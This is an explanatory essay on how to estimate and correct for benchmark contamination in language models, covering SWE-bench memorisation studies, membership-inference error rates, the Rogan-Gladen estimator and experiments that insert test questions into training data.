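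Verified items may also have clearer descriptions, because OpenAI's reviewers threw out the vague ones. If that raised the chance of working out the right file from 68% to 72%, the corrected figure would fall from 25% to 14%. The screening could also explain the whole five-point gap between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench. Fair foils would be issues from the same projects, filed after the model's training cutoff and put through the same review.

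### Clues in the issue itself

The correct path appears in 27.0% of the Verified issues and 25.7% of those from outside projects, but this has little effect on the correction. If the models got all of these issues right, they named the file for 67% of the remaining Verified items and 37% of the remaining outside ones, and the corrected figure would be 48% instead of 49%. A clue that is equally common in both sets raises both rates, and its effect cancels out of the formula.

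Liang and colleagues removed these items and found the same pattern. They conclude that the models' success comes from memorised knowledge and not "simple text matching". This doesn't quite follow, because an issue can indicate which file is faulty without containing its path, as the complaint about `ModelBackend` does.

File names carry a lot of information about which file is faulty. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find the faulty file in a shortlist of 100 and tested it on 300 SWE-bench items kept out of this training. A version that saw only the issue and the file paths ranked a correct file first 55.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for a version that also saw the first 50 lines of each file. When they replaced the paths with meaningless identifiers, the first version's accuracy fell to 0.3%.

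The underlying model may have seen some of these items in its original training, so memory could account for part of the 55.7%. The test was also easier than Liang and colleagues' in one respect, because the model chose from a list and didn't have to know the paths. But a model that knows a project's layout effectively has such a list already, and can name many files by matching words.

Clues like these inflate the corrected figure only if they are more common in Verified than in the comparison set. Checking this is harder than searching the issues for a path. One could ask programmers who know each project to name the faulty file for issues in both sets that they hadn't worked on.

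### Seeing the project, the fix and the issue

A model can have seen a benchmark item to different degrees. It may have read the project's code from before the fix, the corrected code, or the issue alongside the change that resolved it. The model has seen the problem together with its solution only in the last case.

In their second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that needed changing, showed the models the issue and the rest of the file, and asked them to write the missing functions. They measured the overlap between the result and the official fix in sequences of five consecutive tokens (words, symbols or parts of words). The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench items, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on outside projects.

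Here the fame of the project makes little difference, and the overlap drops most between the older SWE-bench items and the newer issues. This is better evidence that models had seen the code for specific items. The threshold correction can't convert the overlap into a contamination rate, though. Every function shares some sequences with the official version by chance, so an overlap of 34.9% doesn't mean that the model remembered 34.9% of the fixes.

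A corrected function usually shares much of its code with the faulty one, so a model could also score well by remembering the old code. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both versions. On Verified, the Claude and OpenAI models' answers were generally closer to the corrected code, though by a smaller margin for the OpenAI models. On the newer issues, all but two models wrote something closer to the faulty code. This difference could mean that the models had seen the older fixes but not the newer ones, or that the newer issues were harder, since a model that solves a problem by itself tends to write something closer to the corrected version.

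In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) test separately whether a model trained on a project and whether it trained on the fix. They first test for the project by giving the model the beginnings of code snippets and counting how often it supplies the next part exactly. They use snippets that recur within the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to predict from context. The count has to be higher than they would expect for a project the model had never seen. This test therefore has its own guessing rate, which they measure on unseen projects where they can and otherwise set at a value such as 10%.

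The second question can be answered without querying the model, by checking whether the fix was still in the project's public code at the model's training cutoff. This assumes that model developers train on recent copies. An item counts as contaminated if the model has learned about the project and the fix was there at the cutoff. On three open models with known training data, this method separated seen from unseen items with an AUC of about 0.9.

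This is a sensible way to avoid confusing a good guess with a memory, but it defines contamination broadly. A model that trained on the corrected file may never have seen the issue, and the file may not show which lines were once wrong. The method estimates how many items the model was exposed to in this sense, whether or not it remembers them.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as recall. Human experts gave models an item's identification number and a few parts of the issue, then revealed more of it in stages and looked for correct details that were not yet in the prompt. Each model produced such details for more than 65% of Verified items, including cases where it named only an affected file or function. The share of items for which a model recalled code from the fix or details of the tests was much lower,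 though still above 18%.

Both figures count successes on Verified, without a false-alarm rate measured on issues the models couldn't have seen. The false-alarm rate for naming a file or function could easily be high, given how well models did on newer issues in the file-naming test. It should be much lower for reproducing the fix, so the 18% is better evidence of exposure, although it excludes items that a model saw but can't reproduce.

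### What OpenAI and Anthropic counted as evidence

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, partly because of contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every item. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the issue, the official fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out information from the model being questioned. Another model judged how much new, specific information the answers contained, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away.

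All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the issue for some items. OpenAI concludes that each had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, but doesn't say what share. Its published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini received only an item's identification number, which consists of the project's name and a number. It produced details of the issue and the correct change to a rule for checking usernames. Knowing Django well would not be enough for this, since the model had to connect the number with the change.
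- Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy project, after GPT-5 described the issue and gave the number. But the official fix deletes those lines, so they were in the project's code before the fix. Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix, and the description was a strong hint about which lines to quote.
- GPT-5.2 remembered while solving a problem that a setting called `edit_only` had appeared in Django around version 4.1. The hidden tests require this setting, but the issue doesn't clearly ask for it. OpenAI links the knowledge to Django's release notes, which a model could have read without ever seeing the benchmark item.

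The last example came from a group of 31 items that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. Solving such items is a better test of recognition than naming the faulty file. If the tests require an arbitrary name that the issue never mentions, a model without prior knowledge will rarely choose it, so the guessing rate is close to zero. But these items are not a random sample of the benchmark, so the recognition rate on them might not apply to the rest.

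Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report published with the model, describes a check for memory in the solutions themselves. Another Claude model compares each attempted solution with the official fix and estimates the probability that the solution came from memory. This auditing model looks for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or the same distinctive comments, and is instructed to disregard similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Like a guessing rate, that instruction is meant to account for matches that don't come from memory, but it relies on the auditing model's judgement, whereas a false-alarm rate could be measured on new issues.

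Anthropic removed an item if any attempt by any of the models it compared looked memorised. With a cut-off of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the items in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On the full Verified benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, so a lead of at least 9.6 points remained after the removal. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

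This is decent evidence about the lead, but the 8% to 15% is not a reliable estimate of the contamination rate. It could be too high for any one model because it combines the items flagged for several. It could also be far too low, because a model that remembers where the bug is and how to fix it may still write the code in its own way. Anthropic notes that the results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder flagged items.

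A table in R&D World (2026) lists a June score of 95.0% on Verified for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark where OpenAI's questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

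### Exposure does not always raise the score

Even a correct contamination rate would not show how much contamination inflates the score. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested how contamination affects scores on three tasks: translating code between programming languages, writing code from a description, and describing code in words. They distinguished models that had seen only the inputs of the test items, only the outputs, both separately, or both as pairs.

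For two larger models, LLaMA and StarCoder, the researchers found suitable items in the published training data and compared them with altered versions that the models had not seen. Only paired exposure made a significant difference, raising scores by about 6% to 22% for writing code and 7% to 18% for describing it. With smaller models they trained from scratch, even paired exposure had no significant effect if the models then had extensive further training on the task.

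LLaMA and StarCoder are old models, and the scores measured similarity to a reference answer, whereas SWE-bench runs tests. But whether a model saw an issue and its fix together or separately is important for SWE-bench, because it may have read the issue on one web page and the corrected code in a copy of the project, with nothing to connect the two. Wu and colleagues would count this item as contaminated, but if Yang and colleagues' result carries over, seeing the two separately would raise the model's score very little.

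Wu and colleagues found that removing contaminated items lowered leading systems' scores on medium-difficulty problems by more than 20% of their original value. The drop shrank from 40% for 2023 systems to 5% for 2025 systems, which they attribute to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems. Some of the drop may be unrelated to memory, because the items they kept are often ones whose fixes developers later rewrote or removed, and these could be harder.

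Chen, Yang and colleagues tested models on the same items before and after disguising them. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, and rearranged and rewrote code without changing what it did. This lowered four models' scores on Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. On issues from after the models' release, the disguise made the models take more steps but did not lower their scores, so it doesn't seem to make problems harder in general. But renaming everything in Django would also hamper a model that knew Django well and had never seen the benchmark, so part of the drop on Verified may again come from knowing the project.

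## Counting training items with measured error rates

To count the items a model has seen, an investigator needs to know how often the recognition test flags seen items and how often it flags unseen ones. Researchers have used the quiz and the file-naming test on commercial models without good estimates of either rate. *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures both rates and uses them to correct the count. The paper calls this task Dataset Usage Cardinality Inference, where cardinality means the number of items in a set. Its main concern is copyright, because how much of a work someone used matters under US law, but the method could in principle also be applied to a benchmark.

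The count starts with a membership test, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given text or image was in its training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the items it trains on, so the simplest test flags an item as seen if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off.

Any decent model can predict a proverb or a standard legal phrase, so more careful tests compare the model with reference models, which are similar models whose training data the investigator knows. Tong and colleagues most often used a test that divides the model's probability for an item by the average probability from the reference models. The test flags the item if this ratio is higher than the ratio for most other items of the same kind.

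### Why the verdicts don't add up

The obvious way to estimate the contamination rate is to test every item and report the share flagged. Suppose the test flags 60% of the items a model has seen and 20% of those it hasn't. The investigator would then report 20% contamination for a benchmark the model has never seen, and 60% for one it has seen completely. In general, with a hit rate of H and a false-alarm rate of F, the flagged share is

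q = sH + (1 − s)F

This equals s only when the misses and the false alarms cancel out, which in this example happens when the model has seen a third of the benchmark. Testing more items doesn't help, because the errors don't average out to zero. The same kind of cancelling made the quiz look accurate on half-seen benchmarks.

Solving for s gives the estimator that Tong and colleagues use:

s = (q − F) / (H − F)

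If the test flags 32% of the benchmark, for instance, the estimate is 0.12/0.40, or 30%.

When the test never misses a seen item, H is 1 and the formula becomes the threshold correction. When the threshold model is true but the language model has forgotten some items, H − F = d(1 − F), so the formula becomes the threshold correction divided by the detection rate. The version with H and F is more useful because it works even if the threshold model is false, since H and F are the shares of seen and unseen items that the test flags, for whatever reason. The table shows a language model with graded memory and a d′ of 1 that has seen half of a benchmark, at the same three cut-offs as the word-list example.

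| Cut-off | F | H | Flagged share | Threshold correction | (q − F)/(H − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 7% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 32.9% | 20% | 50% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 67.1% | 34% | 50% |

An investigator who knows H and F can therefore ignore the dispute about whether memory is all-or-none. However, both rates must come from the same test with the same cut-off, and from items like those in the benchmark. Using the rates from GPT-3.5's fully seen and fully unseen AuTexTification quizzes (70% and 5%) would give an estimate of 66% for the half-seen quiz.

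### The same formula in medicine and machine learning

Epidemiologists have used this estimator since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected women. With H at 0.941 and F at 0.031, the estimated prevalence is 2.4%.

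The standard error is 3.7 points, so 2.4% is hardly distinguishable from zero. About 80% of the variance comes from estimating F with only 32 women. Without the one false positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and a second one would have made it negative. Anyone looking for a low contamination rate would face the same problem and would need many items that the model is known not to have seen.

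In machine learning, the task is a case of class proportion estimation, which means estimating how much of an unlabelled collection belongs to each category. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, give a formula of the same form that needs no cut-off. It replaces the three shares with average scores on the membership test:

s = (benchmark average − unseen average) / (seen average − unseen average)

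If unseen items average 2, seen items average 6 and the benchmark averages 3, the model has seen a quarter of the benchmark. The seen items can come from public collections that the developer is known to have used.

Counting items this way is much easier than identifying them. Liu and colleagues also tried to identify which Wikipedia passages several open models had trained on, while limiting wrong picks to 10% of the passages picked. They found no more than about 6% of the passages the models had seen with any of the scores they compared.

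### When seen and unseen items look alike

The estimator divides by H − F, so it becomes unstable when the test can barely tell seen items from unseen ones. If H equals F, the test flags the same share of the benchmark whether the model has seen all of it or none, and the formula divides zero by zero. Before that point, any error in q or F grows in proportion to 1/(H − F). With n items sampled from a much larger benchmark, and H and F known exactly, the standard error is

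√(q(1 − q)/n) / (H − F)

The table assumes that the model has seen half of the benchmark and that the investigator tests 500 items. The last column shows the effect, apart from sampling error, of using a value of F that is two points too low.

| H | F | Standard error | Estimate with F two points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3 points | 51% |
| 60% | 40% | 11 points | 55% |
| 52% | 48% | 56 points | 67% |

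A larger benchmark reduces the standard error but does nothing about a wrong value of F.

Large language models may well be in the bottom row. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) derives a formula for how well a membership test based on predictability should work, given the sizes of the model and its training set. To check it, the researchers trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. At the largest size, making the training set about nine times larger reduced the test's score from 96% to 55%, close to what the formula predicted. A score of 50% is chance. Modern language models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the formula predicts a score of 50%.

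An investigator therefore can't assume that H is much larger than F. Contamination may still be detectable in some cases, because repetition makes an item easier to recognise and popular benchmark questions appear on many web pages.

### Measuring the error rates on models trained for the purpose

To measure H and F, Tong and colleagues train at least one reference model on a random half of the dataset, along with other data. They then run the membership test on every item in the dataset. H is the share of included items that the test flags, and F is the share of omitted items that it flags. They set the test's cut-off where H − F is largest.

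The items that the reference model is trained on are chosen at random, so the seen and unseen items are equally difficult on average. The lecture experiment used the same safeguard, with actions that one class had seen serving as foils for the other.

They tested the method mainly on image classifiers, models that name the object in a picture, using three standard image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet) and three kinds of network. The dataset in question was usually 500 images. They trained classifiers on 0% to 100% of it, in steps of 5 percentage points, with 30 trials at each step. They averaged the absolute error at each step and reported the largest of the 21 averages.

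Their main result is an error below 0.1, or 10 points. With 42 reference models, the error was between 1 and 7 points in all six combinations of images and network. With one reference model, it was below 10 points in five of the six. The exception was an accurate network on CIFAR-10, where the error was 18 points with one reference model and still 11 with eight. This network classified 92% of new images correctly, so its outputs for seen and unseen images were presumably similar. Simply counting the flagged images gave an error of 29 points for this network, even with 42 reference models.

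A more laborious approach is to train many models on each possible share of the dataset and see which group the target model most resembles. On the simplest network, this took 630 reference models to reach an error of about 3 points, while the corrected count needed eight.

### The book test

Tong and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They used books first published in 2023, which GPT-2 could not have seen, and treated each sentence as an item. They trained GPT-2 further on the opening part of each book, varying that part from none of the book to all of it, together with some older books. They also trained two reference models, each on a different half of the sentences in all 30 books. The table shows the average error in points over 20 trials at each level.

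| Share of the book used | Flagged share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 | 16.8 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 15.7 |
| 40% | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 12.9 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 24.5 | 5.7 |

The middle column gives the error rates. When GPT-2 had seen none of a book, the test wrongly flagged 33.5% of the sentences on average, so F was 33.5%. When the model had seen the whole book, the test missed 24.5% of the sentences, so H was 75.5%. With these rates, the uncorrected count should be about right when the true share is 58%, and its error was smallest at 60%.

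The correction helped at every level, but an error of 17 points for an unused book would be serious in a lawsuit or a contamination check. One possible reason for the error is that the reference models had been trained on half of every book. Even the sentences they hadn't seen came from stories whose characters and style had appeared in their training data, whereas the model at 0% had been trained on none of the story. The right false-alarm rate may therefore have been different at 0%, just as GPT-3.5 picked unseen originals far more often in the half-seen quiz than in the unseen one.

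This test was easier than a real investigation, as were the quizzes given to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 just after they were trained on the items. GPT-2 saw the books three times at the very end of training, so it had little opportunity to forget them.

A membership test that classifies individual items better does not always give a better count, because for counting it matters more that the error rates carry over from the reference models to the target than that they are low. For the books, Tong and colleagues got better results from a simplified test that compared the target only with reference models and ignored other texts. Its scores varied less from one model to another, so the H and F measured on the reference models were closer to the target's.

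Error rates measured on reference models will carry over to the target only if the models closely resemble it, and outsiders don't know how commercial developers train their models. Even if they did, training the reference models would take a great deal of computation. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single reference model for an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters would take more than 1,500 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip. For these reasons, Liu and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for large pretrained models.

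### When recognisable items are likelier to be included

Even with perfect reference models, the estimate can be wrong if developers were more likely to include some items than others. Let item i have its own hit rate Hᵢ and false-alarm rate Fᵢ, and let sᵢ be the probability that it was in the training data. The test flags it with probability Fᵢ + sᵢ(Hᵢ − Fᵢ). Averaging over the benchmark, subtracting the average F and dividing by the average of H − F gives

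estimate = mean of sᵢ(Hᵢ − Fᵢ) / mean of (Hᵢ − Fᵢ)

The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. So

estimate = s + Cov(sᵢ, Hᵢ − Fᵢ) / mean of (Hᵢ − Fᵢ)

If developers had picked the items at random, the covariance would be zero no matter how much the items varied. The estimate is too high if easily recognised items were more likely to be included, and too low if they were less likely to be included.

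Suppose a benchmark has two equally large groups of items, and F is 0.1 for both. In the first group, H is 0.9 and the model has seen 80% of the items. In the second, H is 0.3 and the model has seen 20%. The true contamination rate is 50%. The test flags 74% of the first group and 14% of the second, or 44% overall. The reference models, which saw a random half of the items, have an average H of 0.6, so the estimate is (0.44 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1), or 68%, which is 18 points too high. The covariance formula gives the same error, since the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the average of H − F is 0.5, and 0.09/0.5 = 0.18.

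The estimate is wrong because the items the model saw are mostly from the first group, so its hit rate on them is 78%. With this value, the formula gives 0.34/0.68, which is the correct 50%. H should be the average hit rate over the items the model saw. Measuring H on famous items alone will probably underestimate contamination, as in the earlier example. Averaging H over the whole benchmark will overestimate contamination if the famous items are the ones that leaked.

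That second situation seems likely for benchmarks, because a question that appears on many websites is more likely to be in the training data and easier to recognise afterwards. Reference models trained on each item once will not reproduce the effect of the extra copies, which is another reason their hit rate will be too low.

### Correcting within groups

Tong and colleagues suggest grouping items with similar values of H − F and applying the correction to each group separately. In the example, this gives (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 80% for the first group and (0.14 − 0.1)/0.2 = 20% for the second, which average to 50%. Epidemiologists do the same when a medical test works better for some kinds of patients than others.

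To test this remedy, they chose the training images in a way that should be difficult for their method. They ranked the images by how large an error other models made on them, and made either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked images more likely to be included. Even with the correction applied in groups, the largest average error rose from 6 points with random selection to 11 points. Matching the target to models trained on each possible share did far worse, with its error rising from 5 to more than 60 points, because those models had all trained on random selections.

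Grouping removes the bias only if H − F is about the same for every item in a group, or if inclusion is unrelated to the remaining differences. Finding such groups requires estimates of H and F for individual items, which means more reference models. An investigator might group items by something simpler, such as the subject or length of a question, but most of the bias would remain if it comes mainly from differences in how many copies of each item are online.

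The remedy also fails for items that the test can't detect. In the second group above, with 250 items, the standard error is already 11 points, compared with 3.5 points in the first. If H were 0.1 in the second group, the same as F, the result would be the same whether the model had seen all of those items or none. The investigator would know only that the contamination rate of the whole benchmark was between 40% and 90%. Pooling the groups would produce a single, more precise figure, but it assumes that the undetectable items leaked as often as the others.

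### Making up unseen items

Reference models supply both error rates. Without them, an investigator needs another source of items known to be in or out of the training data, and developers rarely confirm that a particular item was absent. For image generators, Łapacz and colleagues try to solve this problem by making new items that resemble the ones in question. They call their method Negative Unlabeled Dataset Usage Inference.

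A second image generator produces a variation of each image in the dataset. The variations are new, so the model under investigation can't have trained on them. The second generator has to work on a different principle from the first, because a generator tends to predict output like its own easily, and variations made by a similar generator would look like items it had trained on. There was a related worry about the quiz that GPT-4 took after writing the rewordings for it.

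Generated images also contain small artefacts that photographs lack, and a test could detect these instead of memory. Łapacz and colleagues therefore pass the original images through the part of the second generator that compresses and reconstructs pictures, to give them similar artefacts. They then compute several membership scores for every image and estimate how much of the dataset has scores unlike those of the generated images.

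On RAR-XXL, a generator that builds pictures piece by piece, the mean error for sets of 1,000 images was 0.058, or about 6 percentage points, using the best of four ways to make the final estimate. The other three had errors of about 8 points. The whole procedure took 42.5 minutes on one chip. On three similar generators, the errors ranged from 8 to 13 points.

The method did not work on the one diffusion model they tested, a generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture. The method's mean errors were between 22 and 28 points. The true shares ran from 10% to 100%, and if they were evenly spaced at 10-point intervals, always answering "55%" would have given a mean error of 25 points. When real unseen images replaced the made-up ones, the errors on the same model were 7 to 10 points, so most of the error came from the made-up images.

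In Łapacz and colleagues' results, reconstructing the original images increased the mean error in 15 of 20 cases (five generators and four ways of estimating) and reduced it in four, though many of the differences were small. These averages don't support their claim that, at least on the other four generators, reconstruction recovers most of the accuracy lost by using made-up images.

The results also depend on how much the variations differ from the originals. In an experiment on two generators, the average error was 11 points at the chosen setting but 22 points when the variations were slightly closer to the originals. Like the story foils, the variations can be too close to the originals or too far from them. Łapacz and colleagues could find a good setting because they knew the right answers, which an investigator would not know.

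They also left out datasets the model had seen none of, reasoning that existing yes-or-no tests can handle these. For a benchmark, it would be useful to know how much contamination the method reports when there is none, especially because the made-up images led to overestimates when the true share was small.

### What the scores alone can't settle

With made-up items, an investigator can measure F but not H, because there are still no items that the model is known to have seen. Statisticians call the resulting problem mixture proportion estimation. Let N be the distribution of scores for unseen items, M the distribution for seen items, and U the distribution for the benchmark. Then

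U = sM + (1 − s)N

The investigator observes U and N and wants to find s, but M is unknown. The usual solution is to find the largest multiple of N that fits inside U, treat all of it as unseen, and count the rest of U as seen.

This works only under a condition that statisticians call irreducibility, which Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, trace to a 2010 paper by Blanchard and others. Applied here, it requires that M does not itself contain a portion that looks exactly like N. If ρ is the smallest value that the ratio M/N takes at any score, the largest multiple of N that fits inside U is (1 − s) + sρ, so

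estimated share seen = s(1 − ρ)

The estimate is right if ρ is zero, meaning that unseen items get some scores that seen items practically never get. Otherwise it is too low.

Suppose a model has seen 60 of 100 items, remembers 30 of them and has completely forgotten the other 30. The forgotten items have the same scores as unseen ones, so the investigator finds 30 items with unusually high scores and 70 that look unseen, and concludes that the contamination rate is 30%. This is sd (0.6 × 0.5), the same product that the threshold correction returns, because complete forgetting violates the condition.

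Łapacz and colleagues state a different condition, that some scores must occur among seen items but not among unseen ones. The example meets this condition because no unseen item scores as high as the 30 remembered items, yet the estimate is half the true value. Their estimator instead requires some scores to occur among unseen items but not among seen ones.

A graded memory can satisfy the condition. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives a rule for two normal distributions with different means. Under that rule, irreducibility holds here if the scores of unseen items vary at least as much as those of seen items. But in word-recognition experiments, the scores of old items usually vary more. If the scores of seen items have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.25, as in the earlier example, ρ is 0.20, and the estimate will be 80%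 of the true share however many items the investigator tests. The scores of seen benchmark items could easily vary more too, since some items have many copies online and others have one.

Even when the condition holds, it is hard to use if memory is weak. Liu and colleagues estimate the unseen share from the items that look least familiar, since few of these should be seen items. For example, if 10% of known unseen items score below some familiarity cutoff but only 6% of the benchmark does, about 60% of the benchmark is unseen. If the model has in fact seen half of the benchmark, and the scores of seen and unseen items vary equally, this calculation gives 44% seen at a d′ of 1. At a d′ of 0.2, it gives only 15%, because many seen items look just as unfamiliar as unseen ones. Liu and colleagues use a more refined version based on the very edge of the distribution, but there are fewer items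 there to count.

Zhu and colleagues show how to correct the estimate when irreducibility fails, but the correction requires outside knowledge, such as the true status of items with certain scores. We can't tell from the benchmark scores whether a correction is needed. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) explains that conditions like irreducibility can't in general be tested from unlabelled mixtures, because they concern the hidden components.

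### Can anyone establish a false-alarm rate afterwards?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that membership tests can't provide convincing evidence about a commercial model's training data. Such evidence needs a low false-alarm rate, the chance that the test would flag an item if the model had not trained on it. Measuring this rate directly would mean retraining the model without the item, which nobody outside the company can do.

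To get items the model hasn't seen, investigators usually use texts from after its training cutoff. But newer texts mention new events and may differ in topic and style, so a model can predict them less accurately than older texts even if it has seen neither. Choosing items from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but then the results apply only to items from that period. Developers may also have collected some of their data long before the official cutoff and added other data after it, so the supposedly seen items may be unseen and vice versa.

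Another option is to hold back some items from the start, such as unpublished drafts of an article, but Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing a text changes what other people write. In their hypothetical example, J. K. Rowling picks the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also includes "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him.

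Benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. People discuss published questions and write similar ones, so a public question the model never saw may look more familiar to it than a private one. Suppose the test flags 60% of seen items, 20% of unseen public items and 10% of private items, and the model has seen 30% of the public benchmark. The test will flag 32% of the benchmark, and an investigator who estimates F from the private items will conclude that the model has seen 44% of it.

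One of Zhang and colleagues' objections matters less for counting. They note that a model might behave oddly on one item, and that testing it on other items wouldn't reveal this. This is a serious problem for proving that a company used a particular article. But estimating a contamination rate requires only the model's average false-alarm rate over the benchmark's unseen items, which a few odd items will hardly affect. The investigator still needs unseen items that resemble those in the benchmark, and the objections about dates and publication apply fully to these items.

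Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence, including tests that use random strings planted in advance. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later compare the probability the model assigns to that number with those it assigns to all the others the site could have drawn. If the model never saw the article, the planted number has a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%. The number has to be meaningless so that nobody repeats it or writes about it.

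A benchmark maker could do the same for every question, which would fix F at 1% without any unseen items. H would still be unknown, so the corrected figure would be a lower bound on the share of questions the model had seen with their numbers attached. Developers could strip out the numbers before training, and benchmark makers can't add them to copies of existing benchmarks that are already online.

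## Correcting scores in models given test questions on purpose

Developers control their training data, so they can add whole test questions to it, record how many copies of each they added, and see how the trained model performs on them. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this to study memory in language models. Its models also help estimate what a model would have scored if it had seen none of the benchmark, which a contamination rate doesn't measure.

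Hubble models come in pairs trained on the same English web text, but the researchers added book passages, biographies and test questions with their answers to one model's training data. The other model shows how the first would have turned out without these insertions. In the four main pairs, both models have either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training data and did not noticeably change the models' general ability.

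The researchers randomly assigned the questions from each large benchmark to have 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They left out questions that already appeared word for word in the web text, so the counts should be close to exact. Random assignment also makes the questions with no copies fair foils for the rest.

### What repeated copies do to recognition

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, checked how well membership tests separate seen from unseen MMLU questions in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The best test, Min-K%++, uses the tokens in a question that the model predicted worst, after adjusting for how predictable the text was at each point. A question scores high if the model predicted even these tokens fairly well.

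The researchers report the AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the quiz on book passages. It is the area under an ROC curve, the kind used in the word-list experiments, and it equals the chance that a random seen item scores higher than a random unseen one. If the cut-off is one unseen item's score, the hit rate is the chance that a random seen item scores higher than that item. Averaging this hit rate over all the unseen items gives the area.

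The AUROC was 0.56 for questions the model had seen once, 0.79 for those it had seen 16 times and 1.00 for those it had seen 64 or 256 times. The 0.79 is less certain than the other figures because Wei, Godbole and colleagues had earlier got 0.94 after 16 copies with the same model and the same kind of test. The 1-billion-parameter model needed more repetition and reached only 0.68 after 16 copies. The AUROC stayed close to 0.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model that had seen none of the questions, as it should if the two groups of questions don't otherwise differ.

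An AUROC is also the accuracy of picking the seen item from a pair of one seen and one unseen item by choosing the more familiar, so the threshold correction applies with a guessing rate of one half. The correction gives detection rates of 13%, 58% and 100%. If memory is all-or-none, the model fully remembered 58% of the questions it saw 16 times and nothing of the other 42%. A graded memory with a d′ of 1.1 would produce the same AUROC of 0.79, so the AUROC alone can't distinguish between the two.

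Other results from the Hubble models are harder to fit into an all-or-none account:

- After four copies of a Wikipedia passage, an 8-billion-parameter model found the passage measurably more predictable than unseen ones, but it was no better at continuing it word for word. That took 16 copies.
- Each invented biography ended with a long random identifier. The models could reproduce the identifier after reading the rest of the biography, but not from the person's name alone.
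- WinoGrande asks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. When the researchers had inserted its questions in multiple-choice format and then tested them with the gap filled in, the models did worse on questions with more copies.

If a model either remembers an item or doesn't, it should pass all the tests of that item or fail them all. One could give each test its own threshold, but "the share of items the model remembers" would then mean something different for each test.

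This affects estimates of how many items a model has seen, because the hit rate depends on how many copies of each item it saw. Suppose memory is graded, and an investigator measures the hit rate on questions the model saw 16 times, using a cut-off that flags 10% of unseen questions. With the AUROCs above, the test would flag 44% of those questions, but only 15% of questions the model saw once. If the model saw half of a benchmark's questions, once each, the test would flag 12% of the benchmark. The investigator would estimate that the model had seen (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.44 − 0.10) of the benchmark, or about 7% with unrounded rates, instead of the true 50%.

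### What later training erases

The effect on answers is also gradual. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on text that included questions from seven benchmarks. They kept 10,000 questions out and repeated the others between 4 and 144 times. The table shows the results for their largest model. The threshold correction in the last column uses accuracy on the unseen questions as the guessing rate.

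| Copies | Accuracy | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1% | |
| 4 | 67.6% | 32% |
| 12 | 82.3% | 63% |
| 32 | 91.9% | 83% |
| 144 | 95.4% | 90% |

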